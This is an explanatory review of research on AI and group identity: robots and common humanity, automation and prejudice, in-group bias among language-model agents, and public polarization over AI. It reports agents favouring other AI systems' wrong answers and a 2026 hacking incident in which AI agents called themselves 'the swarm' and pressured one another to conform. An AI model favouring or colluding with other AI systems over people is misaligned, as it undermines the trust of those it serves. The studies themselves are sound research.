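The psychologist Gordon Allport noted in 1954 that people belong to groups of increasing size, from family and friends to a nation or race to humanity. He thought people would include and cooperate with more outsiders if they became more aware of a larger group they shared. Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues developed this idea into the common ingroup identity model, in which a superordinate identity turns "us and them" into "we".

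Suppose two hospitals merge, and the nurses from each will cover shifts only for their old colleagues. Once they think of themselves as staff of the new hospital, they cover shifts for anyone who works there. They still favour their own group, which now includes the staff of both old hospitals.

People rarely identify with humanity as a group in daily life, because there is usually no outsider to compare it with. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed that robots could be that outsider. Next to a machine, people of different religions may notice that they are all flesh and blood. They call this closeness to all other humans "panhumanism". They also considered the opposite prediction, that competition for the jobs left after automation would set human groups against one another.

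### Six studies of robot workers

Jackson and colleagues tested these predictions in six studies. They report 3,312 participants in total, although the samples they describe add up to 3,022.

| Study | People | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Rated their anxiety about robots and about human outgroups | More anxiety about robots went with less about outgroups (*r* = −0.18) |
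| 2 | 323 | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that robots were a fad | Slightly less anxiety about outgroups after the first article (*d* = 0.22) |
| 3 | 599 | Rated outgroup members for roles such as doctor or child's spouse, with or without a robot on the list | Ratings 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale with the robot |
| 4 | 729 | Divided bonuses in an imaginary community with or without robots | Black workers got $4.67 less than White workers without robots, and $1.29 less with them |
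| 5 | 583 | Wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or breakfast | More panhumanism after writing about robots, but no overall change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Read about the spread of robots, or a neutral text | More panhumanism, and outgroup ratings 5.2 points higher |

The average effect on prejudice was small (*d* = 0.26). In an experiment, an effect of that size would mean that about 57% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than one who hadn't.

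The fourth study comes closest to modeling a society in which machines have some standing. Participants acted as treasurer and divided $3,000 among 30 workers, whose photographs they saw one at a time. In the version with robots, about a quarter of the workers were machines that lived beside humans with roughly equal status. The gap between the amounts given to White and Black workers was smaller in this version, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap between White and Asian workers, which was smaller to begin with, also shrank, but that could have been chance. The money was imaginary, so dividing it fairly cost participants nothing.

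Some other results have simpler explanations than a new sense of common humanity. In the third study, an immigrant doctor may have looked like a safer choice because the list also included a robot. In the second, both articles were about robots, so the article dismissing robots as a fad may have raised prejudice, rather than the other article lowering it. In the sixth, participants read that robots might soon marry people, take jobs and run for office. They then read a request to consider how they might feel "about other humans", which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

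The first study has a statistical problem. Before part of the analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's answers, to correct for people who rate everything highly. This adjustment can create a negative correlation by itself, because anyone above their own average on one question has to be below it on others.

The fifth study matters most for the explanation. Participants sorted twelve groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and right-wing extremists, into a box that included themselves or one that didn't. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did. People who included more groups were also less prejudiced, so in a statistical model, writing about robots was indirectly linked to lower prejudice through panhumanism. Yet participants who wrote about robots were no less prejudiced than the others. Jackson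 and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar sorting task distracted people, or that the result was a fluke. The link between panhumanism and prejudice is also only a correlation, since the researchers didn't directly control how close anyone felt to humanity.

In VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think*, the sociologist Enakshi Dua questioned whether online samples were representative and said that racism was much more complex than the studies allowed. Noah Castelo, one of the researchers, agreed that robots wouldn't eliminate racism. The team also found the opposite pattern in data from 37 countries. Explicit prejudice rose more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of the link.

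*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 people that adapted the news pages Jackson's team had used, but measured willingness to help instead of prejudice. Participants who read the more threatening version were less willing to help members of an outgroup, but no less willing to help their ingroup. Because the measures differed, both teams' results could be right. But if robots had made participants see everyone as one human ingroup, they should have become more willing to help outsiders, or at least no less willing.

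### Experience with AI

If AI systems bring humans together, people who know more about AI might identify more with humanity. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023) tested this in three surveys of Chinese adults (806, 886 and 981 participants) and a smaller comparison of Chinese and American adults.

They distinguished AI exposure (how often people use simple AI products) from AI experience (using AI in ways that require some understanding of how it works). They measured identity with a questionnaire on how much respondents feel part of, love or care about different groups. Respondents answered the same nine questions about Chinese people and about "all humans everywhere", on a scale from 1 to 5.

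In the Chinese surveys, the researchers subtracted the total for Chinese people from the total for all humans, so someone who scores 30 for humanity and 40 for China gets −10. The result shows how strong human identity is relative to national identity, and the subtraction removes the effect of people who give high answers to everything. The average in the first survey was −12.84, or about −1.4 points per question, so most participants still felt considerably closer to their compatriots.

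In that survey, the correlation between AI experience and the difference score was 0.30, so experience accounted for about 9% of the variation. The correlation with exposure was only 0.06 and could have been chance, so simply having AI around doesn't seem to be enough. Wang and Peng think people who understand AI are more likely to see it as humanlike and close to human ability, and so to treat it as a group to compare humans with. They asked about those perceptions but not about whether people saw AI as an outgroup.

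A difference score can also rise when people feel no closer to humanity. If the person who scored 30 for humanity and 40 for China becomes less patriotic and scores 36 for China, the difference score rises from −10 to −6. The reverse happened in Wang and Peng's unpublished surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. Average identification with China rose from 37.9 in January 2020 to 41.4 that June, while identification with humanity showed no clear change, so the difference score fell.

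For this reason, they used the plain humanity score when they compared 90 Chinese and 87 American participants. The correlation with AI experience was 0.36 among the Chinese and 0.71 among the Americans. This suggests that weaker patriotism among AI users doesn't fully explain the link. However, the plain score doesn't correct for people who choose high numbers throughout a survey, which may be one reason the American correlation is so large.

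None of these correlations shows that AI experience causes people to identify with humanity. Someone who already cares about the wider world may be more curious about new technology. A job at an international software company could give a person AI skills and friends abroad. Wang and Peng tried to rule out some of these possibilities by controlling for education, age, gender, experience abroad and the belief that AI will replace jobs. AI experience still predicted the difference score, but weakly. They could control only for what they had measured, and they called for experiments to test whether the relationship is causal. They ran their first two surveys in June 2020 and January 2021, before most people had talked with a large language model.

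### Threats to jobs and to being human

AI systems could also make people more aware of being human by posing a threat. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of threat from an outgroup: realistic threats, which endanger a group's jobs, safety or resources, and identity threats, which endanger what makes the group distinctive. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to take her job sees a realistic threat. A novelist with a secure income may still feel an identity threat if a program writes as well as he does, because he thought only humans could tell stories.

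Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States videos of robots doing various tasks. Some participants learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only obey. Those who saw the autonomous robots perceived robots in general as a greater realistic threat, to human safety and resources, and a greater identity threat, to human distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats statistically helped explain these attitudes, but realistic threat was often the better predictor.

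A vote of its own would be valuable to an AI system, or to anyone else, only if the system could disagree with people, so political standing might make AI systems seem more threatening in this way. The experiment is evidence of dislike, but not of people forming a hostile bloc. Participants gave up nothing by opposing research on robots, and someone worried about losing control of robots may have good reason to oppose that research.

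*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 311 Americans watched a short documentary featuring either an android with hair and skin or a robot that was plainly a machine. Participants who were told that the robot could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis and chess found robots more threatening if they had seen the android. Among those who heard no comparison with humans, the robot's appearance made no clear difference to how threatened they felt. People may therefore object less to a machine that outperforms them if it is recognizably different from them.

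### When AI divides people

People who feel threatened by machines sometimes view other groups of people more negatively. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies of this with 31,581 participants. Seven of them used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, in which people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, the link remained after the researchers accounted for political ideology and other worries about work, such as companies moving jobs overseas.

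The last study was an experiment in which participants decided whom a company should lay off to cut costs. They chose to dismiss a larger percentage of immigrants when the company was replacing workers with technology than when it was restructuring. Some of them may have assumed that immigrants' jobs were the easiest to automate. Even so, the prospect of automation didn't lead participants to protect all human workers equally.

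One explanation, from *Misattributed blame* (2021), is that people blame immigrants and foreign workers for economic harm caused by technology. In a 2016 national survey of Americans, workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more likely to favour restricting immigration. Castelo told VICE that robots could reduce prejudice only if people knew that machines were replacing them. But telling people may not be enough. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about potential job losses from automation, and their views on immigration and trade didn't change.

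Jackson and colleagues suggest that whether AI strengthens identification with humanity depends on how people picture automation. A humanoid robot on a factory floor can look like a member of another group, while a self-checkout machine looks like an economic change that leaves people competing for work. This could explain why studies of robots and studies of automation tend to disagree. It does less to explain the results of Xu's experiment, which used news pages adapted from Jackson's.

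Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) offer another explanation in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, an earlier version of their article. They argue that a common danger unites people when there seem to be enough resources to deal with it and everyone faces it equally. Robots may meet neither condition, because jobs seem scarce and less skilled workers are likely to lose theirs first.

AI systems may also harm relations between people without threatening anyone. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that when a machine seems to have feelings, people place it closer to humans in their minds. They still think it has less of a mind than a person, so the comparison lowers their view of people too. In one experiment, 280 participants read an article that described AI as either good or poor at understanding emotions. They then placed AI systems and an ordinary person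 on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human:

| Article's description of AI | Rating of AI | Rating of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Poor at emotions | 26.6 | 83.4 |
| Good at emotions | 40.9 | 77.8 |

Next, the participants read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would rather win a gift card from Amazon or Costco. About 65% of those who had read that AI was good at emotions chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill interpret this as less concern for the workers.

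In another experiment, 451 people watched a robot either dance or do parkour. The dancing robot seemed to have more of a mind, and people who watched it saw others as less human than the parkour group did. This effect reversed when the researchers made the boundary between humans and robots clearer by adding that the robot had abilities such as X-ray vision. The results held after accounting for how threatening participants found the robot.

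This reversal fits Jackson's idea that a visibly different outgroup can highlight what humans share. It also suggests that increasingly humanlike AI could have the opposite effect. Wang and Peng's surveys are hard to reconcile with that, because participants who saw AI as more humanlike tended to identify more with humanity. However, seeing other people as fully human isn't the same as feeling attached to them, so the first could fall while the second rose.

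### Human identity and hostility to AI

Studies need to measure attachment to humanity separately from hostility to AI systems. Wang and Peng's measure compares a person's feelings about humanity with their feelings about China, so someone who loves AI and someone who wants to ban it could get the same score. In Jackson's bonus experiment, the pay gap between White and Black workers could shrink whether participants paid the robots generously or gave them nothing. Złotowski's experiment measured negative attitudes towards robots, but a person can fear robots without feeling closer to strangers in another country.

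Research on human groups gives no strong reason to expect identification with humanity and bias against AI to rise together. In Brewer's East African data, groups that thought more highly of themselves didn't keep a greater distance from outsiders. Wang and Peng cite research in which people who identified strongly with humanity tended to be more empathetic, more committed to human rights and less ethnocentric. Such people might be among the first to take an AI system's interests seriously.

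Caring about all humans is different from being proud of not being a machine, and a rivalry with AI systems might strengthen that pride without making anyone more compassionate. In one of Wang and Peng's surveys, people who expected AI to replace almost all jobs identified more strongly with humanity relative to China, even after controlling for AI experience. People who expect to lose work to AI don't necessarily wish it harm, but they have a reason for hostility that has nothing to do with identity. To separate that reason from identity, researchers would need to measure, in the same people, both attachment to humanity and willingness to make AI systems lose. They would also need to include some people whose jobs and safety the AI systems didn't threaten.

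## Do AI systems favour one another over humans?

Language models often favour whatever group researchers assign them to, but there is much less evidence that they favour AI systems over humans. In one experiment, models stopped favouring their own group when researchers told them the other group was human. In another, they followed wrong answers from AI systems slightly more often than usual, but didn't discount wrong answers from humans. "Favour" here describes only behaviour, since these experiments can't show whether a model feels loyalty.

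### Dividing points

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Zongwei Wang's team adapted Tajfel's matrix task for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The instructions described each agent as a pupil at the same school and placed it in one of two groups. Each agent then divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a matrix, and received none itself. In one version, both groups consisted of agents. In the other, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the second group was human, although no humans took part.

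The team used three matrices, which differed in how much the outgroup lost when the ingroup gained. The table gives the points for the ingroup member first and the outgroup member second, followed by the average column that agents chose:

| Matrix | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Average choice, other group agents | Average choice, other group "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12 and −21 | 6 and −9 | 0 and 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
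| Equal penalty | 18 and 6 | 15 and 9 | 12 and 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 19 and −14 | 7 and −8 | −2 and −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Column 7 is the even split, and lower columns favour the ingroup. Agents clearly favoured their own group over another group of agents, but when they believed the other group was human, they chose almost the same columns as when both recipients came from the same group.

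Like Tajfel's matrices, these can't fully separate favouritism from hostility. The shift was largest with the half-penalty matrix, where the outgroup loses least when the ingroup gains, and this pattern looks more like favouritism. But some agents readily left outsiders with negative totals. One gave a groupmate 19 points and a member of the other group −14, and gave support for its own group as the reason. By contrast, people in Mummendey's experiments showed almost no bias when they distributed unpleasant outcomes.

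Wang's team believes that models absorb intergroup bias from human writing but also learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when a human seems to be present. When the researchers made agents doubt that the other side was human, the bias returned. Depending on the matrix and the method, agents chose columns 0.4 to 4.9 places lower when the recipients came from different groups than when both came from the ingroup. The protection may be fragile, because people could create such doubts deliberately.

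By the time the bias returned, the agents had come to believe, correctly, that the other side was simulated, and they treated it much as they had treated other agents. The bias's return therefore isn't clear evidence that they were biased against humans. The instructions also described the agents as schoolchildren, so the group they favoured may not have been AI systems. The experiment is better evidence that a model's behaviour depends on who it thinks it is dealing with, which could still harm people if an agent mistook them for bots.

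### Withholding friendliness

The clearest evidence on whether agents favour their own group or attack the other comes from *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026), which simulated 20 agents in two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, criticize it, or gossip about someone else. Lee repeated the simulation with six families of small language models.

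Agents in all six families were friendlier to their own group when the labels were visible, but treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden. Lee summarizes the difference as 5 to 16 percentage points per turn, although some differences were larger. Qwen3 agents, for example, gave neutral responses to outsiders 30 percentage points more often than to groupmates.

No model criticized or gossiped more when the labels were visible. Agents mostly gave outsiders a neutral response where they would have complimented a groupmate. This is favouritism by Brewer's standard, but it could still leave outsiders worse off. Each agent's trust in every other agent was scored from 0 to 1 and rose after friendly actions. With the Falcon model, average trust between groups was 0.672 when labels were hidden and 0.624 when they were visible, while trust within groups stayed at 0.670. Lee set the rules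 for updating these scores, so the gap shows how small differences can accumulate but doesn't measure any deeper trust between the agents.

Lee also limited how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances, to test whether scarcity made the bias worse. The bias didn't significantly increase for any model. But agents weren't competing for a prize that only one group could win, so this is a weak test of Sherif's theory that conflicts of interest cause hostility.

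Some hostility did appear when Lee told the agents that groups were competing and that cohesion could give them an advantage. Qwen3 agents then aimed more gossip at outsiders, which they had hardly done before. But the standardized effect of the labels was smaller with these instructions in four of the six model families. Three of those models complimented almost everyone, so their compliments could show little favouritism.

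All of Lee's agents were AI systems and none believed otherwise, so the simulation doesn't test whether they would favour AI systems over people.

### "We" and "they" in human writing

Language models learn from text in which people praise their own groups and complain about others, so the models may do the same without belonging to a group themselves. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024). A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

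Among the 56 models that received only the opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". Human-written text from the web had a similar pattern, with corresponding figures of 68% and 70%. Models trained further to follow instructions or match people's preferences generally showed less bias. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found comparable gaps in Chinese, and found that instruction training often narrowed the gap in positive and negative tone but had less effect on toxic language.

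Hu's team also tested whether the training text caused the bias by training several older models further on social media posts by American Democrats and Republicans. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are". The training raised these figures to 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the posts, a model trained on the rest was about as biased as before the training, or less biased.

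None of this suggests that the models were loyal to other AI systems. In one example, a model's "We are" sentence was a company's apology for an inconvenience, and in another, "we" referred to talented young people. The model had continued a text in a voice that a human writer might have used, and "they" could have referred to anyone. A model trained on partisan posts could become hostile to Republicans or Democrats without treating humans as an outgroup.

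### Preferring text by other models

Models may also favour text written by other models even when they aren't told who wrote it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films. In each pair, one item was described by a person and the other by a language model, with no label identifying the author. For products, the model wrote its advertisement from facts extracted from the human-written one, so both described the same product.

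The researchers also asked 13 people to make similar choices, because the models might simply have written better descriptions. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with a description by GPT-4:

| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, models still favoured model-written text more than people did for products and papers, but not for films. Only 13 people took part, too few for a reliable comparison, and they were research assistants rather than actual customers. Some models also tended to choose whichever option came first. The researchers tested each pair in both orders, but think this tendency could still have hidden part of the preference for model-written text.

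Preferring a style is different from being loyal to a group. A magazine editor who likes short sentences may accept more articles by former newspaper reporters without any loyalty to reporters, and would accept a poet who wrote short sentences just as readily. Similarly, a model might choose a tidy, upbeat advertisement because its training rewarded text like that. It would then also choose a human-written advertisement in the same style, and reject a rambling one written by an AI system.

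Laurito and colleagues suggest that writing in a model's style may create a halo effect, in which a model judges a product more favourably because of the prose describing it. Models may also react to signs of a writer's class, race or nationality that are missing from machine-written text. The researchers cite evidence that models can sometimes recognize machine-written text, so group bias remains possible. A better test would vary the style and the label separately. If a model preferred the same advertisement when it was labelled as AI-written, style couldn't be the reason.

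A preference for AI-written text could disadvantage people even if it has nothing to do with loyalty to other AI systems. Job applicants who couldn't afford a good writing assistant might lose out to those who could. But that would divide people by their access to AI rather than separate humans from AI systems.

### Following an AI majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, did use labels, and told models truthfully that they were AI assistants. Twelve models answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned the answer it had given alone and adopted the wrong one:

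| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

Models followed participants labelled as AI assistants more often than they followed unlabelled ones. They followed participants labelled as human slightly less often than unlabelled ones, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the labels were meaningless colours, models were much less likely to follow participants whose colour differed from their own. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to humans. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, so adding the label changed little.

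Following AI assistants isn't necessarily favouritism, because many of the questions were science or logic problems, which a model could reasonably expect another AI assistant to answer well. That doesn't explain the results for the colour groups, since there was no reason for either group to be more accurate. Models asked to reason step by step adopted unlabelled participants' wrong answers only 6.7% of the time, and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance.

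### Newer models

Nearly all the models described so far are small or old. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Anthropic Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds of a point-sharing game. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider.

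Group labels mattered much less when agents could keep points for themselves. Twelve OpenAI models showed a large label effect when they had to give all the points away, with a median gap of about 6 points between what groupmates and outsiders received. The gap fell to about 2 when the agents could keep points. Wang's agents couldn't keep any points, so their favouritism might also have been weaker if they had been able to.

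GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism in the normal game. Astra gave both recipients five points in 590 of 592 replies. Chen then replaced the ten rounds with invented records of how the groups had behaved. The table shows how many more points each model gave its own group than the other group, with negative numbers meaning that the outsider got more:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
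|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the agents were copying what they had seen their group do, not acting out of attachment to it. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more than favouritism towards its own group. Most of the larger models also gave more to an outsider who had treated them generously than to a stingy groupmate.

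In another version, members of the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agents for five rounds. The agents' favouritism rose in some models and fell in others, with no general pattern. Agents could not spend points just to reduce the other group's total, so these experiments don't show whether they would sacrifice anything to make an outgroup lose. Chen's groups had names such as Blue and Gold, and a model that treats those groups equally might still treat humans and AI systems differently.

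### Attributing an identity to a model

Tajfel and Turner's theory requires people to have made a group part of their self-concept, and it isn't clear what would count as a model's self. It could be the underlying model, its developer's whole family of models, the character it is playing or a single conversation. These would give it different ingroups. A model might treat another copy of itself as a groupmate, or as an opponent because the copy is working for somebody else.

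Researchers often assign AI agents the identities that define their groups. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), an agent's "ingroup" consisted of agents with similar assigned personas. Favouritism in such an experiment may be role-play. Models may also recognize a famous experiment and reproduce its result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed modest favouritism in a minimal group task, and less in a counterfactual version than in the standard one. The model refused to divide anything in 10% to 24% of cases when it had no assigned personality, but in less than 5% when it had one. Researchers who count only the answers they receive may overlook such refusals.

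A line of text can also change which group an agent favours. When Chen moved agents to a new group, nearly all the models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. Some models kept saying they belonged to the old group while giving their points to the new one, an inconsistency that people can also show. But a person who changes sides usually has to live with old friends and a reputation, while an agent has these only if its developers give it a memory.

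Some evidence suggests that these identities are not entirely superficial. Chen's agents rarely accepted a free offer to change groups, even to join a richer one, and usually explained that their groupmates had treated them well. Soffer and colleagues also point to investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressured one another to conform. This group behaviour occurred outside a psychology experiment, but calling themselves a swarm isn't evidence that the agents were hostile to humans.

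Results from one model may not apply to another. In Chen's game, experience of earlier rounds increased favouritism by nearly 8 points in GPT-5.6 Terra but by almost nothing in GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI made both. Developers can also retrain or replace a model, so a bias researchers measure this year may not exist in next year's version.

An AI system with a vote would probably need a more stable identity, at least so that officials could tell whether it had already voted. It might also have a long memory of how humans and other AI systems had behaved. If Chen's findings extend to that situation, this memory could affect its behaviour more than the label "AI" does. The system might copy what it had seen other AI systems do, whether that was favouring one another or treating humans fairly.

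## Are people forming hostile camps over AI?

People show little sign so far of forming hostile camps over AI. Many supporters of both main US parties dislike the technology and want the government to do more about it. But surveys about AI rarely measure how people feel about those who disagree with them, so some hostility may have gone unnoticed.

People can dislike AI or disagree about AI policy without disliking people on the other side, and only dislike of the other side resembles affective polarization. Suppose Anna can't stand chatbots and wants a tax on companies that replace staff with them, but her brother doesn't want the tax. So far, she dislikes AI and disagrees with him about policy. If she stops inviting him to dinner because of his views, she has come to dislike him for being on the other side.

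### Predictions of a split over consciousness

The social scientist Lucius Caviola argues in *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, a chapter revised in 2026, that people will disagree deeply about whether AI systems are conscious and deserve rights. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has warned of "social ruptures" over the same question. According to Hohmann's *Sentient AI*, Birch fears that people could split into a camp that sees future AI systems as sentient (able to feel) and a camp that sees them as unfeeling.

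Caviola's argument starts from the difficulty of defining and measuring consciousness. An AI system can behave like a person even though it works very differently inside, so two people can watch it plead not to be switched off and disagree about whether it is conscious, with no test to show which of them is wrong.

People also have emotional and economic reasons to take sides. In an earlier essay, *AI rights will divide us*, Caviola expects many people to bond strongly with AI companions and want them protected. But companies could lose trillions of dollars if AI workers owned themselves, and customers might not want to pay more to spare AI systems from suffering. People worried about safety might also oppose giving AI systems more freedom. Letting AI systems vote would raise the stakes further, because they are easy to copy and could soon outnumber human voters.

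*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a future in which some AI systems are conscious but only a small minority of people recognizes it. If those people were impassioned, they could still make the issue contentious, and might even side with AI systems that rebelled.

These are good reasons to expect disagreement, but they don't show that people will hate one another. A question nobody can settle may leave most people unsure rather than divided. Bonds with AI companions may not produce a movement for AI rights either. Caviola notes that people care for their pets while overlooking animals on factory farms, and they might likewise love one chatbot and ignore the AI systems working out of sight. Economic interests also may not line up with the two camps, since a company that sells AI companions might profit from treating the AIs well.

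*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that people on average thought even the most advanced AI was about as conscious as an ant. Many people gave advanced systems very low scores, while others gave very high ones. The study describes this as polarization, but differing views about AI consciousness don't show that people dislike those who disagree with them.

People who disagree about whether AI is conscious may still agree on policy. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, argue that public deliberation could reveal policies that both sides accept for different reasons, or produce compromises. For example, a woman who believes her AI companion has feelings and a neighbour who finds the idea absurd might both support a ban on chatbots that beg users not to leave. She would want to spare the chatbot distress, and he would want to protect its users from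 manipulation. Bales and Gabriel acknowledge that deliberation can be slow and hard to sustain.

### Sentient AI in opinion surveys

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American opinion on these questions since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from 1,099 adults surveyed in November and December 2024. When asked whether sentient robots or AI systems already existed, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether they were possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. The unsure were the largest group on the second question, which doesn't fit a society divided into two camps.

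In the same sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The researchers also surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. This group showed less support for a ban (57%) and less moral concern for AI. This is a reason for caution about studies of AI attitudes that rely on such volunteers, even when the website matches them to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

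In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, 71% agreed that sentient AI systems would deserve respect, and 38% favoured legal rights for them. With majorities that large, many people must have supported both a ban and respect. Their views are consistent, because someone who thinks a machine could suffer has a reason to oppose building it, but they are hard to assign to a "pro-AI" or an "anti-AI" camp.

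### Party and personal use

Surveys about AI in general show more dislike, but it doesn't closely follow party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers surveys of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, mostly the same people. Respondents said whether they thought AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative, whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, and whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area. The table shows the results for June and July. Heavy users had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

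| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact will be negative | 41% | 36% | 54% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres nearby | 69% | 54% | 64% | 60% |

The difference between the two parties' expectations of AI was small enough that it could be due to chance. Expectations differed much more between users and non-users, although this may be because people who dislike AI avoid it. Users and non-users don't form two clear camps either, since 45% of adults had used AI a few times or less in the past month, and their expectations fell between those of non-users and more frequent users.

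Democrats were considerably more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but most Republicans wanted it too. Between the two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. If AI were becoming a partisan issue, the parties would probably have moved apart.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025, also found little division by party. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society. Age mattered more, as 57% of those aged 18 to 25 did so, compared with 44% of those aged 65 or over. Parties and families include people of different ages, which should make hostility over a division by age less likely.

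The answers to the survey's moral questions are more worrying, because participants in Weisel and Böhm's experiments were more willing to harm a group defined by its moral position. About 27% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that creating AI was wrong regardless of its benefits, and a similar share agreed that humanity had a moral obligation to take advantage of it. Only 7% strongly agreed with the first statement and 4% with the second. The psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello argues that attitudes to AI have shifted from preferences to judgements of good and evil. If that is true, hostile camps would be most likely to form among the two minorities who agreed with these statements.

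In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. Asked which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". The list had no neutral option, which may have pushed undecided people towards "concerning". Some respondents added comments such as "AI is the ruination of the entire world".

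Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate's position on one AI policy. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support candidates who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican voters in strongly Republican states turned against Republican candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI. For these voters, opinion on the policy outweighed party loyalty, though respondents were only predicting how they would vote. The experiment also didn't measure whether respondents disliked ordinary voters with different views.

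### Overlapping opinions and unsettled parties

Many people have mixed feelings about AI, which makes it harder for camps to form. Gizmodo (2026) reports a poll in which 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 56% said they used AI platforms such as ChatGPT. At least 13% must therefore have said both. Ipsos (2026) found across 32 countries that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, and increasingly felt by the same people.

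Opinions on AI are also only weakly related to people's wider worldviews. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries to sort respondents into eleven groups based on their values and social position, but not their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. If dislike grows when people's identities align, as Mason argues, AI is unlikely to divide people into hostile camps yet.

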